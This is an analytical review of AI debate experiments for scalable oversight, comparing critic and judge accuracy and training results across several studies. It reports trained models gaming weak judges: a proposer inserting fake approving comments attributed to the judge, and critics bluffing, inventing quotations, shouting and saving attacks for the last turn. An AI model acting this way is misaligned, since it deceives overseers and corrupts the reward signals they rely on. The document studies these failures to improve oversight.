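The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking answers than producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of problems but classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. Debate still failed for some pairs, so a critic doesn't always help when checking is easier than solving, and this advantage can't explain why the results differed between pairs.

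The difference did track whether the critic classified answers better than the judge could alone. The first column of scores below is the critic's macro-F1, calculated from the verdict shares in Elasky and colleagues' paper. The other two columns are the judge's scores before and after the single critique.

| Debaters and judge | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
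| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In the first three pairs, the judge started well below the critic's level and ended up close to it. In the last two, the judge had nothing to gain from the critic. The gpt-oss judge solved fewer problems than the critic but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

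Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. A judge that only summarises the critic can be persuaded to abandon its own reasoning. They had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and record whether the judge had checked the answer for itself, for example by tracing the code or deriving the rule. Among correct verdicts, judges in the successful pairs had checked the answer at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%.

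The same review found that judges typically accepted wrong answers in two ways. On the puzzles, they usually adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it, so they missed mistakes in the rule itself. On code, the two weaker judges mostly repeated the debaters' claims.

This explanation is tentative. The two conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters, and five pairs is a small sample in any case. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable ones. No human checked a sample of Claude's classifications for reliability.

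Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal have since cast doubt on the second condition themselves, in a revised version of their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), dated 7 June. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though it was instructed to check for itself.

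This is hard to reconcile with the AI review, which found independent checking in 98% of the same judge's correct debate verdicts. Perhaps the judge checked what the critic pointed to and found the same things. In any case, if the judge is exactly as accurate as the critic, a developer could use the critic's opinion as the label instead. That would be fine if the critic were known to be honest, but the judge is meant for cases where the critic's honesty is unknown.

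### The two worked examples

The original version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) illustrates both outcomes with programming problems. The full transcripts in the paper contradict important parts of both accounts.

The successful example asks for a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has size 1, which gives

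$$n + (n-1) = 2n-1.$$

The proposer's program rejected a requested total *s* as too small only if it was less than the number of nodes, *n*. With *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it therefore built a tree, although no tree of three nodes has a total below 5. A judge without a critic tried the sample inputs and an easy extra case, found nothing wrong, and accepted the program. Elasky and colleagues report that the critic then pointed out that the total must be at least 2*n* − 1, and the judge confirmed the error with the input *n* = 3, *s* = 3 and changed its verdict.

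In the transcript, the critic had formally agreed with the faulty program and reported no bugs. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the correct bound and saw that the program might fail. But its instructions told it not to change position, so it decided to call the program correct in the speech anyway. The judge found the failing input, remarked that the critic had missed the bug, and marked both of them wrong. The judge may have picked up the bound from the critic's reasoning, which appears in the printed transcript, but nobody raised the objection openly.

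This example is less flattering than the one in the post. Holding a critic to its first opinion can make it withhold a correct objection. A critic that got a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer would have had a good reason to mention the bound.

In the other example, a program must find the smallest number of grid points to block so that the points within distance *n* of the origin are cut off from the rest. If *n* = 0, the answer is 1, because blocking the origin is enough. The program Elasky and colleagues describe prints 4. A critic correctly objected, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that isn't in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

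But the printed program does handle the special case, printing 1 when *n* is 0. The critic had misread the program and claimed that it simply multiplied *n* by 4, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection. The program was still wrong. For any positive *n*, it rounds *n* up to the next power of two and multiplies by 4. This gives 32 for every distance from 5 to 8, but the true answer rises over that range. The judge never questioned this formula, and the critic called it the correct solution. All three models had accepted the same mistaken idea, and the argument was about the special case instead.

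A third transcript, from the Opus puzzle experiments, comes closer to the mechanism that Elasky and colleagues describe. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the whole input grid into a second corner of its answer and considered whether this was an error, but dropped the idea and, like the earlier critics, officially agreed with a wrong answer. The judge went back to that corner, found that the input appeared only once in each worked example, and rejected the answer. The critic's notes probably led the judge to the right place.

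Some of the descriptions in the paper's examples were wrong on basic points of fact, and they came from the same AI review that produced the rates of independent checking. This weakens the explanation for the macro-F1 scores. The scores themselves are unaffected because they come from comparing verdicts with the answer keys.

### Is a critic who may agree really debating?

In a comment on the post, a debate researcher whom the authors address as Julian objected that a critic who is free to agree looks like part of a "scaffolded grader" rather than an opponent. He argued that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial case, because otherwise it only tries out ways of arranging prompts.

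Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate is not adversarial. They wanted a fair comparison with consultancy, in which nobody has to defend a view they think is false. They also propose a reward scheme that could turn the format into a game. When the two sides disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise. They plan to train models under this scheme and under a zero-sum one.

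That reply addresses what to do next better than it addresses the original complaint. No model in these experiments was rewarded for winning, so the critic had no incentive to find the most persuasive objection and the proposer had none to hide its errors. The results therefore support giving a weak grader a second opinion from a stronger model. They provide little evidence for or against Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because no debater was trying hard to lie.

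The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 had exaggerated the gain, since a judge can score higher on it by accepting and rejecting in more balanced proportions, even when guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that, on code with the larger Qwen pair, random judges with the same acceptance rates would have put debate ahead by about one point, compared with the 14 they observed. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairs. They found significant gains on Youden's J too, which is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones, and is zero for a judge who guesses. The choice of measure does not seem to explain the result.

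Another commenter noted that every critic and judge came from the same model family and might miss the same errors. The researchers thought this likely and said they would test a mix of model families.

### Adding mathematics

The June version of the post adds three pairings on competition mathematics, although Elasky and colleagues had doubted after an earlier pilot that problems marked only on the final answer were a suitable test. They now count five successes among eight pairings. The gpt-oss pair, which gained nothing on code, is one of the new successes, so the same two models can benefit from debate on one kind of task and not on another.

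| Pair, on mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

These gains are much smaller when measured against the answer-only column. Consultancy lowered every judge's score because the proposer's speeches persuaded the judge to agree. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points but answer-only judging by only 4.9. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by 6.4 points but does no better than answer-only judging. The smaller Qwen judge scored higher with the answer alone than with debate.

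A developer can always leave out the proposer's speeches when grading answers, so answer-only judging is the more practical baseline. Debate beats this tougher baseline by 15 to 19 points in the three original successes, but on mathematics it comes out ahead for only one pair.

### Auditing debate before using it

Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers find out whether debate is likely to help before they rely on it for a new kind of task. The audit has three steps:

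1. Take a small sample of the new tasks and label the answers as correct or incorrect.
2. Compare how well the critic and the judge each classify those answers on their own. If the critic is no better, don't use debate.
3. Run some short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.

The audit is sensible and takes little effort, but so far it is a rule drawn from the same five pairs it explains. The experiment with the larger judge gives it some support, because the gain shrank as the judge caught up with the critic. The contradictions in the worked examples suggest that people, not just another model, should read at least some of the transcripts in the third step.

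The first step is difficult on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because nobody can reliably label the answers. If experts label them and are systematically wrong, the audit will favour critics who share their mistakes. The third step doesn't need labels, so a developer could still learn that a judge was ignoring the critic, but it would be much harder to learn that the judge was following a bad critic.

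Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to fuzzy tasks as an untested hypothesis. They hope a critic could point to a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal, or a confounding factor in an experiment, so that the judge has less to assess than the whole piece of work. This is plausible, but critics in their experiments also objected to correct answers, in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates. They think false objections are harder to make plausible on the puzzles because anyone can check a claimed rule against several worked examples, whereas an invented account of what a program does can convince a judge that doesn't run it. A judge of research proposals usually has no worked examples to check and no program to run, so false objections may mislead it too.

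## What happens when models are trained to win debates about verifiable tasks?

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues did not show what happens when debaters are rewarded for winning. Three teams studied this in 2026, two by training models and one with a substitute for training that needs less compute. All three found settings in which adding a critic made the proposer's answers more accurate than they were with only a weak judge's reward. But in both training experiments, the critic also learned to manipulate the judge.

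### Early evidence from hidden-text debates

The first positive result came from debates about stories that only the debaters could read. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to defend whichever answer they assigned it. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate to the end from each speech, used the judge's final confidence as a score, and trained the model to prefer the speech that scored higher.

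The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the starting version. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

With training, debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

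Refutation seems to have contributed little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the judge benefited mainly from comparing both sides. The experiment could not show whether debate improves a model's answers, because the debaters did not choose which answers to defend.

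### Training both sides on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the proposer write its own answer and measured whether the answers improved. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems on its own. The model being trained, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that and quickly passed it.

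A single model played both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic, with different instructions for each role. Both could reason privately before writing. For each problem, the training software picked one turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several versions of the chosen turn. It continued the debate from each version to a verdict, then trained the model to produce the more successful versions more often. About half of the training therefore went into Alice's solutions and half into Bob's critiques.

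A little algebra shows what Alice's reward *r* (her share of the judge's votes) and Bob's reward 1 − *r* encourage. Suppose Alice is right with probability *p*, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. Leaving aside penalties for length and format, Alice's expected reward is

$$pa + (1-p)b = b + p(a-b).$$

Alice can raise her reward by being right more often, which increases *p*, or by getting the judge to accept more wrong answers, which increases *b*. In RLAIF, she has no opponent to counter the second strategy. In debate, Bob gains by exposing wrong answers, which lowers *b*, but also by talking the judge out of correct answers, which lowers *a*.

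Under RLAIF, accuracy on the validation problems rose to a peak and then fell, while the reward kept climbing and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. With debate, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. The peaks were 72.6% for RLAIF, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for RLVR, the method that trains on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the other two:

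$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

The percentage is less certain than it looks because it is one small difference divided by another. It would be under a quarter if debate's true peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval (73.7%), or about two thirds if instead the RLVR peak were at the bottom of its interval (75.9%). The figures pool four debate runs and three RLAIF runs but only one RLVR run. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics are overconfident, since their analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

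They rightly consider the stability more important than the extra two points. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that has to be stopped in time. However, they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two-player training stable, and slower learning could by itself delay hacking. It would not obviously explain the higher peak, but an RLAIF run at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

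Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, and Alice learned to hack the judge even faster than in ordinary RLAIF. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### How the unopposed proposer fooled the judge

Without a critic, Alice learned to add remarks to her solutions that approved her reasoning and seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, who was not part of this version. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also wrote in a very authoritative tone, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

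In one published example, a boss delivers nine letters to a secretary in numerical order during the day. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for the typing after lunch.

Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be the first one typed. This gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. She added imagined comments in which Bob and the judge agreed with each step, and predicted an "easy win". The judge went through the same argument and accepted it.

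But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the older letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come in any of *k* + 1 positions or be finished already, so there are *k* + 2 possible orders. The correct total, counting the case in which nothing is left, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 448 + 256 = 704.$$

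The judge never questioned the assumption about letter 9, an omission that a critic could point out in one sentence.

### What the critic learned

At his best, Bob found a specific error that the judge could check. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible product of two expressions whose sum was 8. She turned the problem into a cubic equation that needed three positive roots, but used a condition that does not guarantee them. Her answer was about 15.86, slightly below the true minimum of about 15.97. Bob pointed out that the equation has only one real root at the value she had used. The judge checked his claim and rejected her answer.

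Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. Instead, he learned to point to steps that Alice had skipped and to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. Kenton and colleagues tried telling him to act as an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, but this made no difference in the end because the reward he was trained on favoured rejecting solutions.

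In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that Bob also learned to write critiques full of bold type and capital letters, insisting that the judge must reject Alice's "catastrophic" and irrefutable mistakes. They think Bob has a built-in advantage because he can tailor his attack to a solution he has already seen, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

The experiment worked only because they limited how much Bob could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. If the judge rejects nearly everything, *a* and *b* in the formula above are both close to zero, so Alice gains almost nothing by being right. That explains why she would stop learning, but not why her accuracy would fall.

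Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. The instructions stated the limit, and Bob lost reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words he was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy held up. However, some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

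The collapse would have been partly visible even without an answer key, because a critic that wins almost every debate is suspicious. But a critic could also win that often because the proposer is very bad, and milder hacking would be harder to spot. In October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) called debate a promising training method but still listed preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

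The judge may cause some of Bob's trouble. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. A critic that can tell correct answers from wrong ones may still be unable to persuade a stubborn or inconsistent judge.

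The task makes these debates harder to judge because only the final answer counts. A solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer, so the judge may have to solve the problem again to know whether the flaw matters.

### Weaker judges and misaligned instructions

Kenton and colleagues also deliberately weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. They expected this judge to rely more on what the debaters said. They compared three formats: Alice's solution alone, her solution with Bob's critique, and her solution with Bob's critique and her reply to it.

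The weakened judge's performance declined most with Alice alone and least when the debate included a reply, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, her accuracy under the weakened judge came close to her accuracy under the normal judge without a reply. Adding a reply gave no such advantage under the normal judge, where the critique had already preserved the judge's performance.

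Bob constantly bluffed against the weakened judge, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice learned to respond with bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in this format. Kenton and colleagues regard this as tentative evidence for longer debates, even though neither side behaved as they had hoped.

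In another test they instructed Alice to give a convincing but wrong final answer. At first she complied, and once told the judge that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Accuracy started very low, but training raised it to about the same peak as in the normal runs. By then her behaviour was indistinguishable from that of an Alice who had never received the instruction.

This probably happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false solution. Accuracy also recovered under RLAIF, which has no critic, although debate again kept the judge more reliable. When Bob was told to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as before.

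This is a mild test of misalignment, as Kenton and colleagues say. The bad behaviour came from a sentence in the prompt, and the reward contradicted it from the start. A model that had learned to deceive, and was careful about when to do it, might be much harder to correct. (They also hope that fewer mistakes in supervision would keep models from becoming more broadly misaligned, which is a claim about policy transfer.)

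### Better answers from a worse judge

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that answers became more accurate but judging got worse during the same training run. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the main judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In one debate format, the critic spoke once, and in the other, the proposer replied to the critique before the critic spoke a final time.

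With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy fell between that of a proposer trained on the judge's verdict alone and that of one trained on the answer key, as the researchers had expected. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods no longer differed clearly. That judge could already classify almost every answer correctly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

In the longer format, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it started rejecting correct answers. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then denounce the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also swayed the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

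Alice's answers improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. The formula for her reward allows this because her benefit from being right depends on *a* − *b*, the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 5% after the critic learns to pressure it into rejecting answers. If 80% of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 43%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 25, but a correct answer still earns Alice more reward than a wrong one.

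A developer who only wants a better proposer might accept this, since the critic isn't used in deployment. But verdicts like these would be useless for checking finished work, and protocol transfer requires accurate verdicts. The learning signal would also disappear if the critic got the judge to reject everything.

These results come from one random seed per setup. Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the judge-only baseline, and they did not test which parts of the debate format mattered. They treat the experiment as an illustration and do not claim it shows that one method is better than another.

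Kenton and colleagues raise another doubt. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, and they think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments) to leave room for improvement. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning to solve problems with fewer tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems without this limit. They also kept Bob's critiques short, which may be why their judge stayed more reliable, although the models and training method also differed.

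### Selecting winners instead of training them

Full training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that won. This is called best-of-*N* sampling. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it does show what a judge's verdicts would favour. Their procedure works from the end of the debate back to the beginning:

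1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads each solution together with one critique and says "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" is the score.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the score it would get if the critic drew *m* critiques and used the most damaging. With *m* = 1 the critic is unoptimised, and the result is a plain average.
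4. They then calculate which solution the proposer would choose if it drew *n* solutions and kept the one with the highest score from step 3.
5. Finally, they use the answer key to find how likely the chosen solution is to be correct.

The calculation in step 4 needs no further sampling. If a solution ranks *k*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance that best-of-*n* selects it is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

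The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* = 1 and an 18% chance when *n* = 10. Raising *n* puts more pressure on the proposer and raising *m* puts more on the critic, so the researchers could vary the two pressures separately.

A stronger critic matters most when only a few critiques mention the real flaw. The invented scores below cover two solutions, each with three critiques.

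| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

A proposer judged on the average would choose the wrong solution, while one that expected the strongest critique would choose the correct one. But if one critique of the correct solution were a convincing lie with a score of 0.10, expecting the strongest critique would lead the proposer to choose the wrong solution instead.

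Arcadia Alignment ran this on 28 problems that its main debater, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually failed but sometimes solved. The main judge was a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 (an older set of the coloured-grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step). A full set of solutions, critiques and replies took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500 for each problem.

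On the programming and Lean problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic countered this judge hacking. On the grid puzzles, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but on the Lean problems it lowered accuracy while making the proposer win more often.

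Longer debates also give the models more text to reason in, so Arcadia Alignment gave a proposer working alone a matching amount of extra thinking. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on code and puzzles, but it did worse on Lean.

Making the critic stronger had almost no effect overall. It helped in five of the programming cases, where the better critiques found a specific input that seemed to make the program fail. In at least one other case, even the strongest critic found no such input, and selecting for more damaging critiques lowered accuracy.

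A published example of the successful kind is less reassuring than it looks. The program had to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with several equal arms, starting from the centre. With two arms of length one, the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also got 6 and called it a match, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique got 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's score fell to zero.

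The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first end, one step back to the centre, and then an average of *E* steps to reach the other end. From the centre, it steps towards the other end half the time and otherwise has to come back and start again, so *E* = 1 + ½(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = 3. Both critiques got this calculation wrong. The winning one gave a false counterexample but happened to reach the right verdict on the program. The judge, which could reply with only one word, evidently did not check the counterexample, so selection here rewarded a confident claim that a number did not match.

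### Does the critic have to learn?

These studies reached different conclusions about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that proposers trained with fixed-weight critics did no better than under RLAIF, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the proposer and critic must be trained together. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that a fixed critic with good instructions was enough on most problems. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

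| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the proposer | Full training | Full-length debates, small training runs | Selection from 50 solutions |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | MATH problems | Code, grid puzzles, Lean proofs |
| Main judge | Smaller model that reasons | Much smaller model | Weaker model, one-word verdict |
| Can the critic reason privately? | Yes | Yes | No |
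| Fixed critic | No better than RLAIF | Not compared | About as good as an optimised one |
| Last speaker in the longer format | Proposer | Critic | Proposer |

The most natural explanation is that training applies more pressure than selection. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, whereas training can gradually teach a proposer tricks it would almost never have produced at the start, and spread them across all problems. Kenton and colleagues found that such tricks generalise to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A fixed critic may therefore cope with the best of 50 ordinary solutions but still fail against a proposer that has learned over thousands of debates how to get past it.

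Arcadia Alignment accepts this possibility. Its researchers think a stronger critic might help only once the proposer starts exploiting a fixed critic, and this rarely happened in their tests. On code and puzzles, the proposer also scored close to the maximum after the critique and reply, so a stronger critic could add little. Their estimates became noisier as they put more pressure on the critic, and they say they cannot rule out a small benefit.

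The "fixed critic" in the selection experiment was also stronger than its name suggests, because with *m* = 1 a solution's score is its average over 50 critiques. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers separated the effect of averaging over more critiques from that of picking the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had little effect except on code with replies included. In DeepMind's training, each of Alice's solutions faced only one critique. But training also averages over critiques in a sense, because it makes many small updates, so this difference probably explains only part of the disagreement.

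Neither result settles the matter. Kenton and colleagues report their fixed-critic runs in only one sentence, alongside runs that allowed draws. A fair test would train the same proposer against the same judge twice, once with a fixed critic and once with a critic that learns. The answer would matter a good deal for the cost of training, because a fixed critic would avoid most of the instability of training two players, including the critic's drift into shouting.

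### When is a reply worth having?

Evidence on rebuttals is equally mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that, with fixed models, rebuttals had almost no effect on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals helped only with the weakened judge, while Arcadia Alignment found that they helped on two kinds of task and hurt on the third.

A weak judge might help explain the first two of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain them fully. Arcadia Alignment's judge had to answer in one word without reasoning, much like DeepMind's weakened judge, and a judge that cannot work through a critique itself may need the proposer to do it. But when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason on the programming problems, the results barely changed, and the main change was that a proposer without a critic became more accurate.

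The quality of the critiques may also matter. To save money, Arcadia Alignment did not let the debaters reason before they wrote, and its instructions forbade the critic from conceding. The critic often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, if it found one at all. A reply is useful when the critic has raised many false objections. Bob, by contrast, could discard weak objections in private, and his word limit left space for only one or two, so Alice had less to answer.

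The order of speaking probably matters too. Wells and colleagues gave the critic the last word, and it saved its harshest attack for the end. They suggest having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is false. In the other two studies the proposer spoke last, which protects correct answers better but also lets a proposer defend a wrong answer one last time.

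This second risk could explain the harm on Lean. When a critic says that a program fails on an input, the proposer can trace that input line by line, and the judge can follow. Many arguments about a Lean proof are about whether a theorem exists in the software library, or whether a command will complete a step. The judge had neither the library nor the software that checks proofs, so it could only decide which debater to believe. The proposer had instructions to defend the proof and never concede, and it became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

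## Which features of verifiable tasks does debate depend on?

Debate needs a task where a critic can raise a small objection that the judge can check and that refutes the whole answer. An answer key lets experimenters measure the judge's accuracy, but it does not by itself make a task suitable for debate. Software can check every step of a Lean proof, yet when Arcadia Alignment let the proposer reply in debates about Lean proofs, accuracy fell, probably because the judge had no way to check what the debaters said.

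### What the answer key is for

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, neither the judge nor the debaters saw the reference answers, and no debater's reward depended on them. Training without the answers would have produced the same debates and the same weights. But the researchers could not have measured accuracy or the judge's correlation with the truth, so they could not have told whether the training had worked.

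The team had to adjust the game before it worked, for instance by limiting the length of critiques. The answer key let them measure accuracy, which presumably helped them see which adjustments were improvements. A developer working on research tasks would have to choose the rules without that help, or choose them on a verifiable task and hope they work for research too.

Most experimenters pick questions with known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions one exception, a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues on subjective questions. The experiment measured how the debaters' persuasiveness related to their own prior beliefs, instead of whether the judge was right.

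A faulty answer key can make a reasonable debate look like a failure. Elasky and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to run debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks with tests. The judge's false-positive rate was 90% with debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced the difference to faults in the tasks and tests. The instructions for one task were to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them. The programs failed the test, so the experimenters' scoring counted the judge's decision as a mistake, even though the judge had read the task correctly.

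A review that relied mostly on AI models found problems in 646 of the tasks, or 57%. The models could have been wrong about some of these, but they found nine of the ten user-reported faults that the researchers looked up, without being given the bug reports.

### What the debate needs from the task

Debate first requires a verdict that is either right or wrong. A contest program either passes all its tests or doesn't, so the judge has one question to answer and the two debaters can't both deserve to win. Research rarely has such a verdict, since a study may be good enough to justify a follow-up but not to justify deploying a model. A developer can still ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this direction worth pursuing?", but two judges who agree about all the evidence may answer it differently because they have different standards.

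Even programming tasks can lack a clear verdict. The most common fault in BigCodeBench was a description with two or more reasonable readings, which the review reported 552 times. Elasky and colleagues dropped four tasks because the readings led to opposite verdicts and no small rewrite could fix this. A critic can win a debate about such a task by insisting on the other reading, without finding a mistake. More precise wording helps, and would help with research questions too, but a very precise question may no longer be the one the developer cares about.

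The judge must also be able to check the objection without trusting either debater. In one of Elasky and colleagues' puzzle debates, the critic worked out the right rule but then misread the proposer's answer, claiming that the ninth row contained a 7, a colour that never occurs in the examples. The row had a 6 in that position, and the critic repeated its claim even after the proposer quoted the row back. A judge could still settle the dispute by checking the row.

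In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming debates, the critic nearly made this kind of objection. The program had to find the cheapest combination of two types of machine that reached a required capacity. It used a shortcut that works only if, as the number of second-type machines increases, the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. In the strongest critique, the critic correctly said that rounding can break this pattern. But the program handled both examples the critic tried, and the critic ended by asserting that a bad case could exist.

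There was a bad case very close to the critic's own first example. In that example, a first-type machine handles 2 units and costs 3, a second-type machine handles 3 units and costs 4, and the buyer needs 6 units. If the buyer needs 9 units instead, the options are:

| Second-type machines | First-type machines needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 |

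The program compares the two middle costs, 13 and 14, and discards the last option because 13 is lower. It returns 13, but the right answer is 12. A judge shown this input would have needed only a few sums to reject the program. The judge didn't have the input, so it had to decide how seriously to take a general worry, much as a reviewer of research would, even though the task had an answer key.

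Even when a judge can check an objection, it may not do so properly. In another of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the judge rejected a correct program on the grounds that one line would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above it prevents this.

A third requirement is that a single flaw is enough to refute the proposer's claim. For example, one failing input refutes the claim that a program passes every test. A short debate can therefore replace a full inspection, because the critic needs to find only one mistake. In one set of instructions, Kenton and colleagues tell the critic, Bob, to find "the single, outcome-changing error" and leave out minor issues.

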